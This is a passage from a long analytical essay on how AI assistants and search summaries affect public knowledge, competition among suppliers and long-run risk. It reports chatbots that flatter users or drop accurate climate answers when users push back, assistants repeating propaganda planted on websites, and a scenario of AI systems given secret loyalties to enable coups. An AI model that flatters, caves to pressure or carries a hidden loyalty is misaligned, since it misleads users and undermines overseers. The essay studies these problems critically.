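Outsiders can't verify these explanations. Musk had made claims about white genocide in South Africa, so many people suspected that the May change reflected his views. But even if xAI's account is accurate, one employee could alter what a large audience read without anyone else's agreement. If the public were split evenly among a hundred independent firms, each firm would have the same weakness, but one edit would reach only a hundredth of the public.

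Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when the questions were in English, which suggests that censored Chinese text in their training data is not the only cause.

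A chatbot's refusals depend on the subject as well as its country of origin. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a 2025 study that put 100 questions, mainly about Kosovo and the Western Balkans, to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice, a Russian assistant. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate, and Alice refused or evaded the most questions. DeepSeek's results on these questions don't show how it answers questions about Chinese politics.

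American companies also limit AI answers about politics. Xu and colleagues found Google's AI Overviews on 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all the searches they tried. Google says it avoids sensitive topics, but it doesn't publish its criteria, and it showed Overviews on 26.6% of health searches. Leaving out a summary seems much less intrusive than slanting one, because the reader still gets the ordinary search results.

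### Slant that nobody ordered

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A similar tendency can distort factual answers. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report, covers a study by University College London and UNESCO. The researchers asked 15 models about common climate misconceptions, then had the user argue back. Accuracy fell by 30% to 35% over several rounds, and in most cases a first objection that the answer didn't seem right was enough. Accuracy didn't change when the user only claimed to be a climate sceptic. Some models seem to hold firm on other subjects. UA.News cites a Brennan Center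 finding that leading chatbots kept rejecting conspiracy theories about rigged voting when users insisted.

The climate researchers also tested 12 languages besides English. The same model answered nearly half of the questions differently depending on the language. Speakers of two languages can therefore get different facts from the same model, even if nobody intended it.

Unintended behavior can look as if a system's owner ordered it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinion, so it looked for its maker's opinion.

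Most American models seem left-leaning to American readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans reported a lean. Asking the models for neutral answers reduced the perceived lean. The study measured how readers perceive answers, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it.

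The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) counted 74 false answers among 400 and reported that Grok's errors favoured the right while those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude favoured the left. This evidence is weaker because the result depends on which falsehoods the testers chose. If the pattern is real, rival assistants give the public a choice of slants, but people who use only one assistant are still exposed to a single slant.

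### Planted pages and paid placements

Someone can influence an assistant without controlling its model or instructions by publishing material for it to find. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about a false story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to sheep. Six repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites, according to Euronews (2025).

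The Decoder reports that chatbots repeated the false claims in that audit at rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Each rate is based on only 30 prompts, some of which NewsGuard wrote to imitate a person trying to spread the falsehood. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. These figures are useful as a stress test, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda.

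A widely used assistant is a more attractive target for campaigns that plant stories, because one planted story can reach far more people. But a large company can afford to hire more people to look for them. A hundred small suppliers that all used the same search index would be vulnerable to the same planted stories, and each would have fewer resources for finding them.

Advertising also gives outsiders a way to pay for influence. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them affect ChatGPT's recommendations. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. In Google's results, Xu and colleagues found sponsored links on only 2.2% of pages with an AI Overview and none inside the Overview, though their sample contained few shopping searches.

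The advertisements documented so far appear separately from the answers. There is an incentive to go further, because a herbicide maker would pay more for an assistant to recommend its product than for an advertisement below the answer. Outsiders would find it difficult to detect a paid recommendation, since it can use the same words as one made on merit.

### Would steering change minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the experiments covered 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

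A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views about 3 points more than reading a short written argument did. That is 41% more, which implies that the conversation shifted views by roughly 10 points in total. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point on average. The most successful models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model combining the best methods would shift opinions by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. A model's owner can choose its training and instructions, so these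 results suggest that an owner could deliberately steer users' opinions.

A later preprint from the same research group, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), reports that AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are better evidence than a rating on a scale because participants had something to lose.

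Daily life differs from these experiments in several ways. Researchers paid the participants to spend several minutes discussing politics with a model that was trying to persuade them. Most people ask assistants about other things, and those who do discuss politics also hear from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns. A rough calculation shows how much exposure matters. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them 10 points, and two-fifths of the shift lasted, the average across all voters would be

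0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

That could matter in a close contest, though a change in opinion doesn't always change a vote. The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. Rival assistants with different slants would partly cancel each other out, which wouldn't happen if one assistant dominated.

A system can also steer people without arguing for anything. A summary can leave out an inconvenient fact every time someone searches, and readers have no reason to suspect it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. A small influence of this kind could reach many more people than political conversations do.

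### Why outsiders struggle to check

Anthropic disputed part of the election test because the researchers had used Claude through a programming interface, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Disagreements like this are hard to settle because companies can change a model, its instructions or its search tools without notice. Xu and colleagues needed considerable engineering to study Google's summaries for 40 days from one location.

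Companies could make the work easier by disclosing more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists 100 kinds of information and gives AI developers one point for each kind they disclose. The list covers how they built a model (including its training data and computing power), what it can do, and what happens after release (including how people use it). The index doesn't measure accuracy or fairness, so a company with a high score could still make a poor model.

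The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the compilers revised the indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use. They also assessed a different set of firms. xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, scored 14 each, and the index no longer included an open research project that had topped the 2024 table.

The newcomers can't account for all of the decline. The 11 firms other than xAI and Midjourney average about 45, still 13 points below the earlier figure. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new indicators may explain some of those losses, but Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. So disclosure probably did decline at some large developers, though by less than the drop in the averages. IBM scored 95, so commercial firms can evidently disclose far more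 than most do.

Published system prompts reveal only some of the ways a system can be steered. Anyone can read the prompts that xAI has released, but they don't show a slant that enters through training or a rule in the search software.

### How quickly do companies correct themselves?

Companies act fastest when an answer is bizarre and many people see it. In May 2025, xAI explained Grok's remarks about South Africa within about two days. OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Grok's behaviour was easy to spot because it posts many of its replies publicly on X. The instruction behind the remarks might have lasted longer in an assistant whose replies are private.

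Fact-checking can also work within days. In late October 2026, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against a candidate in Texas, according to UA.News. After fact-checkers widely debunked it, the same tools cited the debunking. Microsoft said reliable information had been scarce when Copilot first answered. But when Full Fact put questions to several models before and after publishing its fact-checks, some repeated false claims even after the correct information was available.

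Rival companies correct some of the omissions in widely used systems. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, refused questions about Chinese politics, and in February Perplexity released a retrained version that answered them. This did not force DeepSeek to change its own assistant, so it helped only people who knew to look elsewhere.

Competition may also encourage errors, because people comparing assistants can see a refusal as a fault. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, Perplexity went from repeating none of the false claims in NewsGuard's test to repeating almost half. The rise of live web search contributed to both changes, so competition may not be the main cause.

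Competition can penalise an inaccurate assistant only if users know which one is inaccurate. Claude gained a lot of market share before the midterms despite its poor results on voting questions, which few users could have known about. NPR published those results on 2 November, the day before the election, after Michigan's deadlines for registering online or by post had passed.

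## Have regulation, payment and open models reversed any of these effects?

Companies can fix a bizarre answer within days, but it is harder to bring back a website's readers or the people who used to answer questions on Stack Overflow. Whether these losses can be reversed matters for the argument about long-run risk, because harms add up only if they last. A harm that a new rule could undo within a year or two would be weak evidence of a larger decline compared with one that persisted despite serious attempts to undo it.

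Most attempts to reverse these effects are too recent to judge. By early December 2026, regulators had changed what Google offers publishers, and AI companies were paying some large publishers. There is still no good evidence that either change has brought back readers or led people to produce more public knowledge.

### Britain's rule on publishers' content

Publishers that wanted to keep their text out of the summaries in AI Overviews used to have to give up the short extracts under their links in ordinary results as well.

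On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used its new powers over Google to change this. Its decision, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), applies to anyone who makes content available on the web, so it covers a hobbyist's page about clover as well as a newspaper. Google has three main duties:

- It must let publishers withhold their content from the training of its AI models and from the grounding of AI answers, both in search and in products such as Gemini. It may not push their sites down the ordinary results for doing so.
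- It must give publishers figures on how often their content appears in AI search features and how often people click on it.
- It must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to open them.

The deadline for most of this was 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

Google made several changes early. In March it said it was developing an opt-out, and in June it began reporting how often a site appears in AI features, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). It opened the opt-out to sites worldwide on 31 August. On 1 December it added clicks to the reports, also worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

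The announcement about clicks didn't mention the CMA, but the timing makes it likely regulation was a large part of the reason. The CMA still has to judge whether Google has complied, partly from reports the company must file every six months in the first year.

The rule doesn't require Google to remove content that its models learned from before a publisher opted out. It also lets Google use withheld pages found in open-source datasets, which the CMA chose not to restrict because anyone can use them.

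Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler without blocking the search crawler. The CMA considered this about as effective as the controls it chose, but less proportionate.

### Why opting out may not bring readers back

Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out alone can restore traffic. Links inside summaries brought few visitors in their experiment, so they conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get traffic from a search with an Overview whether it opts in or out.

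Suppose the gardening magazine is the top result for a question about weeds. In the experiment, the top site received about 12 clicks per 100 searches when an Overview appeared above it, and 23 when the researchers hid the Overview. If only the magazine opts out, Google can still write an Overview from the university's page and the Reddit thread. The magazine still gets about 12 clicks, but loses any visits from links inside the Overview. It would get 23 only if so many sites opted out that Google stopped showing an Overview for that question.

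Publishers might therefore gain by leaving only if they leave together. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation is in a stronger position, since Google can't get the same facts elsewhere until other sites report them.

Publishers have been reluctant to opt out of Google's AI search features. Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out* quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, saying that "everyone is holding off" until they see click figures. A representative of The Economist Group didn't think the company had tested the opt-out control yet. Publishers can't leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode, because one control covers both. Some fear that opting out would remove them from the news carousel that Google now places inside Overviews, and Google hasn't said whether it would.

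Turkey's competition board believes that publishers who don't use the opt-out haven't necessarily chosen freely to stay. On 8 October it imposed interim measures that require Google to set conditions for using publishers' content in its AI search features, according to *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026), an analysis by the Istanbul law firm BASEAK.

But an opt-out might help publishers even if few of them use it. Google needs good sources, so the threat of losing them gives it a reason to send publishers more readers. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, told Digiday he believes Google would rather do this than pay for content. Google has already made links in its AI features more frequent and more prominent. If people click on them more as a result, the rule will have done publishers some good.

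### What the new click figures can't show

The new figures include the percentage of a link's appearances that lead to a click, because people can see a link many times without clicking on it. Google says that for half of the sites that appear in AI features every day, this percentage is higher in those features than across all of search.

Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* reports an early check of ten sites by the search consultant Nati Elimelech, who found a click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in web search overall. This looks much worse for publishers than Google's finding, but both can be true, because Google counts every site equally while Elimelech gives more weight to sites that appear more often. Ten sites are far too few to represent the web, and the gap between AI features and ordinary links may be wider than his figures show, because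 the web search figure includes the AI features.

Another consultant, Lily Ray, looked at more than 30 sites and found that the rate depended heavily on what a page offered. Giveaways and sweepstakes often had rates of 13% to 21%, since people have to visit the site to enter. Collections of quotations and greetings had rates of almost zero despite millions of appearances.

Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that none of these figures measures how many readers publishers lose to AI answers. If 3% of people click on a link in a summary, a publisher still doesn't know how many would have visited without the summary. Google also released the controls worldwide, which makes the British rule harder to evaluate because researchers can't easily compare Britain with countries where publishers have no such choice.

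Page-level controls should allow a better test from March. A publisher could withhold a random half of its pages from the summaries and compare their visits from Google with those of the other half. This would show whether opting out helps that publisher, but not how many readers all publishers would regain if the summaries disappeared.

### Europe and the United States

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025 over concerns that the company imposes unfair terms on publishers and that its privileged access to their content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). In July the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's AI search opt-out, and their answers could affect the outcome of the investigation, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators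 quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*.

Five French industry groups filed another complaint against Google on 29 October. Google had launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July, and the groups compared their members' traffic before and after. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* cites people close to the case who report widespread falls, though their size varied widely between sites and between pages. The complainants chose the data, and traffic may fall anyway in late July and August because of summer holidays. A comparison with similar sites in a country that already had AI Overviews would be more convincing.

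The Commission has moved faster on other parts of Google's search business. In July it found that Google ranked its own services, such as shopping and flights, too favourably. The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, and the fine equals 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

Another European order requires Google to share daily search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots for five years at cost-based prices. Google failed to win permission to leave out more than 90% of unique queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The order could weaken an important advantage Google has as the dominant search firm. But the data go to other companies, so they don't replace the public answers that people once found on Stack Overflow.

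American courts have also left Google's search business intact. In September 2025, a year after ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he rejected a proposal to let publishers opt out of having their content used for AI.

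Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that in a separate case in September 2026, another judge refused to break up Google's business in the tools that sell advertising on publishers' pages, and chose rules on its conduct instead. Better terms could raise what publishers earn from each visit, but wouldn't bring more visits.

The publishers Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google in 2025 over the effects of its AI summaries. Agarwal and Sen say their experiment doesn't establish a breach of competition or copyright law. The experiment may still be useful in copyright cases, where courts consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market.

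In *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that the British rules, as first proposed, didn't address the causes of Google's market power. The CMA has since imposed requirements on fair ranking and data portability. A rule on how Google offers people a choice of search service was still a proposal in November, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026). Google still handles more than 90% of British searches.

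### Who gets paid

If readers don't return to publishers' sites, AI companies could pay publishers directly. The Wall Street Journal valued the 2024 deal between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported the same year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit doesn't share that money with the users who wrote the posts.

Small publishers have little chance of licensing deals with AI companies. An AI company can license articles from many newspapers through one negotiation with News Corp, while a contract with a gardening magazine might cost the company more in lawyers' time than the articles are worth. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could concentrate both money and visibility among publishers that are already powerful.

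Licences may also protect the largest AI companies from competition. A $50 million annual licence would cost 10 cents per user for an assistant with 500 million users, but $50 per user for one with a million. A newcomer could buy a smaller licence or do without, but its answers might then be worse.

The fee Google pays for citing an article doesn't replace everything a visit provides, since a visitor may also subscribe, come back or remember the magazine's name. Agarwal and Sen add that publishers funded by licence fees could become highly dependent on Google. They suggest this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its deal.

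Courts have so far helped only a little with payment. Anthropic's settlement with authors covered pirated copies of books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't set a price for reading a public web page.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets websites charge for crawling without negotiating individual contracts. A website sets a price, and a crawler's operator must agree to pay it before the crawler can copy a page. In principle, even the smallest site could use it. However, it can't readily be used against Google, because Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for AI Overviews and ordinary search. Separate crawlers would have made it easier to charge Google, which is one reason publishers wanted them.

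Anyone can still read and reuse Wikipedia for free, but large companies can pay Wikimedia Enterprise for faster and more reliable access to the data. Google became a customer in 2022, and the Wikimedia Foundation later announced agreements with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. This income can help cover the cost of serving bots, but it can't replace the readers who might have become editors.

### Bargaining together

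Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information form large groups to negotiate with AI companies. Each group would appoint a trusted organisation to bargain over payment, permitted uses and what the AI company must disclose. Members would have to stop AI companies from getting the same material by other routes, or the companies would have little reason to negotiate.

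This addresses the problem that publishers gain nothing by opting out alone. If the magazine, the university and the Reddit amateurs all withdrew together, Google would have much less to write a summary from. But competitors who agree on prices may break laws against cartels, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to exempt such groups.

Bargaining will be difficult on subjects that many people write about for free, because a group can't withhold pages that belong to non-members. It should work better for local news or specialised research, which have few substitutes. A group strong enough to win high fees could also make AI too expensive for small developers. Vincent and colleagues hope to avoid this kind of concentration by having several powerful groups, but they don't test whether this would work.

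Canada's law on payments for news gives some idea of what could happen. Meta responded in August 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay news organisations C$100 million a year. Bargaining laws can get publishers paid, but a company that doesn't need the content can stop carrying it. Google probably needs web pages for its summaries more than Facebook needs news, so publishers would have a stronger bargaining position.

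A legal right to payment may not be enough if publishers lack bargaining power. One response to the CMA's consultation argued that this had weakened European publishers' right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. The CMA says it will bring forward further measures on a fair exchange of value if they prove necessary. In August a French press association asked its national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

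### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models make people less dependent on the companies that sell closed ones, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Some governments and universities have gone further by building public models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They released the parameters, published the training methods and documented the training data, which excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

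A public library could run Apertus on its own computers, and no company could secretly change that copy's instructions. Researchers could also look for omissions in the training data, which they can't do with ChatGPT. The developers included material in more than a thousand languages, so the model might preserve some knowledge that systems trained mainly on English leave out. Researchers would have to measure whether its errors differ from those of commercial models.

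The library would still need chips and a search index, and the Swiss team used thousands of Nvidia chips to train the model. Most importantly, people would have to use the library's assistant instead of the summary Google shows them automatically. Open models let more people run AI, but computing power, distribution and users can remain concentrated. Vincent and colleagues similarly argue that open models may not spread power if the best closed models stay ahead or if only companies with a lot of capital can profit from open ones.

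Public models don't solve the gardening magazine's problem either. An assistant that answers from its parameters sends the magazine no visitors, whether a university or a company trained it. A public search service with prominent links might send it some, and the European order on search data could help someone build one.

The responses so far have focused on publishers' control and income and on competition between suppliers. Few try to bring back the programmers who stopped posting answers in public. The measured results are mostly changes in company behavior, and there is little evidence yet of effects on public knowledge.

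| Response | Effect it targets | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| British rule on publishers' content | Lost control, visits and credit | Google offers an opt-out and click figures worldwide; no measured recovery in visits |
| European and Turkish cases on AI search | Unfair terms for publishers | Turkey has imposed interim measures; no measured recovery in visits or income |
| Orders to share search data | Google's advantage from its search records | No known effect on what the public can find |
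| Licensing deals | Lost income | Large publishers receive payments; effect on the amount of reporting unknown |
| Charges for crawling | Unpaid copying and the cost of bots | No known measurement of its effect on publishers |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Cost of supplying data to AI companies | Some income; no known effect on the number of editors |
| Collective bargaining | Weak position of individual publishers | Payments from Google in Canada, but Meta removed news; untested for AI on a large scale |
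| Open-weight and public models | Dependence on a few developers | More developers supply models; effect on public knowledge unmeasured |

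## Are these effects the early stage of a larger risk?

People who see a gardening magazine's lost visits as the early stage of an existential risk need to explain how such small harms add up to a permanent loss. For a long time, most writing on existential risk described much more sudden events.

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that he thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not as a combination of events that are bad in total. In the version most often applied to AI, an extremely capable system pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and takes the resources that people need to survive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover.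 Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

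Damaged public knowledge makes the blackout in this story harder to recover from, though it doesn't cause the blackout. Kasirzadeh's view depends on such interactions, since harms that didn't interact would not produce a collapse.

An invented example shows how a threshold can work. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a society each year, and the society repairs 20% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage settles at 50 units, where yearly repairs equal new damage. Now suppose that above 60 units, the weakened institutions can repair only 10% a year. A shock of 8 units takes the total to 58, and the society recovers. A shock of 15 units takes it to 65, where repairs are only 6.5 units a year, so the damage keeps growing towards 100. To recover, the society would have to cut new damage below 6 units a year, although damage was stable at 10 units a year before the shock.

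Ord and Kasirzadeh agree more than the two labels suggest. Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a decisive moment, the cyberattack, and Ord's book discusses permanent dystopias that could arise without anyone wanting them. They differ mainly over which earlier events count as part of the danger.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation in them, even while everything appears to work.

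The argument begins with the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests reasonably well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff, so both have to keep people at least somewhat healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI did the work, this second reason would disappear even if the laws stayed the same.

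Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources such as oil. A government with oil income depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so dependence on people is only one of the things that keep governments responsive.

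Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep such an idea in circulation without bearing any of the harm.

The changes could also reinforce one another. People who lose their wages would normally turn to the state for protection. But if the state gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has less reason to listen to those people and more reason to please the companies. This could happen without an AI that seeks power or a person who wants the outcome. For example, a hospital that replaces its staff with a more accurate system may be making a sensible decision.

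*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing as stated. A common objection is that people who no longer earn wages could own shares in AI companies or receive money from taxes on those companies. Defenders can answer that both depend on laws, which a state has less reason to uphold if it doesn't need its citizens. The disagreement is about whether legal rights can survive without economic bargaining power. Retired people are some evidence that they can, since most no longer work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and receive generous pensions. However, they live among working relatives whom the state does need, so their case doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

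The process Kulveit and colleagues describe has hardly begun for public knowledge. AI companies pay News Corp and Reddit because they still need what people write. That need would shrink if AI could investigate new events and test new herbicides by itself, and writers would lose whatever bargaining power they have now.

### How knowing less could become dangerous

A society that knows less, or knows it less reliably, may fail to notice other dangers. Suppose a new lawn herbicide kills bees. Beekeepers post about dead hives, a reporter sees the posts, a university tests the herbicide and a regulator bans it. If the beekeepers ask AI assistants instead, each may get a reasonable private answer about mites, and the pattern never becomes public.

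In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call the general problem epistemic erosion. They expect AI to produce plausible material much faster than people can check it, until many people give up trying to tell what is true. Marchal and colleagues add that human experts might stop critically reviewing the work of AI scientists. In both cases, societies would become less able to correct mistakes, including mistakes about AI.

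This danger doesn't depend much on the number of suppliers. With a hundred assistants, the beekeepers' questions would be spread across a hundred private records, and the pattern might be even harder to spot. A single dominant company would have all the questions in one place, though it might not look for the pattern or publish what it found.

### How control over knowledge could become permanent

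The other danger is that a few firms or governments come to control what people learn, and use that control to protect the economic and political power they already have. This danger depends largely on the number of suppliers. A company that supplied most people's answers could play down criticism of itself, and its critics would have to use its system to reach the public. It could then attract more users and spend the profits on computing power and lobbying.

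Research on radio suggests that a medium's effects depend heavily on who controls it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared districts with better and worse radio reception. Radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while broadcasts favoured the Weimar government. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his government took over the broadcasts, radio was helping the Nazis within five weeks. The technology and the audience were the same, so the change in control over content probably explains the reversal.

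Grey and Segerie describe research on facial recognition that shows a similar feedback loop. Governments that want to control their populations buy surveillance systems. Companies that won such contracts increased their total software output by nearly 49%, which gives governments better tools to buy next time. The evidence concerns surveillance in an autocracy, not assistants or search, but it shows political control and AI development strengthening each other in practice.

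Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine a faster version of this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People seizing power have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could replace the people who might refuse, that a developer could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, and that a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems. A coup would be a decisive event, but years of growing concentration could make it possible.

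Both dangers depend on four further claims: that the present effects last, that they compound, that there is a point of no return, and that the result would be existential. The danger of permanent control also requires that having few suppliers makes correction harder. Someone who gives each of these five claims a 60% chance of being true, assuming the previous ones are, should give the argument for permanent control only about an 8% chance, though that would still be alarming for a loss that nobody could undo.

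### Do the effects last?

Readers' habits seem to recover quickly. When Agarwal and Sen hid Google's AI Overviews, people clicked on results almost as often as they did on other searches, though the summaries had existed for well over a year. If Google removed AI Overviews, much of the traffic would probably return.

People who stop contributing to public knowledge may not return. Experts have little reason to visit a forum with few questions, and nobody has a reason to ask questions there once the experts have left. The number of questions on Stack Overflow was still falling three years after ChatGPT's release. A reporter who has retrained as a teacher is also unlikely to return to journalism because search traffic to news sites improves.

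In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. If AI spreads at that pace through medicine, law and government, institutions will have time to adapt, and changes from the first few years will be a poor guide to the permanent ones.

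The argument that AI will spread slowly because organisations must reorganise to use it fits hospitals better than search engines. People who used Google got AI Overviews without reorganising anything, and programmers left Stack Overflow within months. Public knowledge may therefore change faster than the institutions meant to protect it. But slower adoption elsewhere would still matter for gradual disempowerment, because states and companies would go on needing people for decades.

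### Do they compound or correct themselves?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI.

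The objection is partly right. Publishers have sued, regulators have changed Google's conduct and Wikipedia's editors have banned most AI-written text, all within a few years. Any forecast that leaves out such reactions will exaggerate the danger. But Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, which she draws as a zigzag on a rising line. She claims that the ability to recover weakens over time.

Resistance also has to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won because the studios needed scripts and AI couldn't write good enough ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes lose their force once employers can do without the strikers. Past victories by workers who were still needed therefore can't show whether resistance would succeed once they aren't.

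Markets correct a harm only if customers dislike it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs or make value judgements and decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others, so a company that followed its users' ratings could make the problem worse. Ratings given at the time don't show whether users remained satisfied later.

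*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how these individual cases might connect to gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win most of the business if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully.

Some of these effects have probably compounded already, since websites that lose readers to AI answers block crawlers, which may protect the largest AI companies from competition. But this sequence has only a few steps, and nothing yet suggests that it speeds up with each round. The evidence so far shows that some harms worsen one another and others lead to a remedy.

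### The record of past alarms

People have often feared new media more than they needed to. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with a paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Radio did not ruin that generation, and people later had similar fears about television, video games and social media.

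Alarm about online misinformation followed a similar course after 2016. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and finds that most people see little false and inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group with strong motives to look for it. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that generative AI will have little effect on this pattern, because falsehoods were already easy to produce and reader demand limits their spread.

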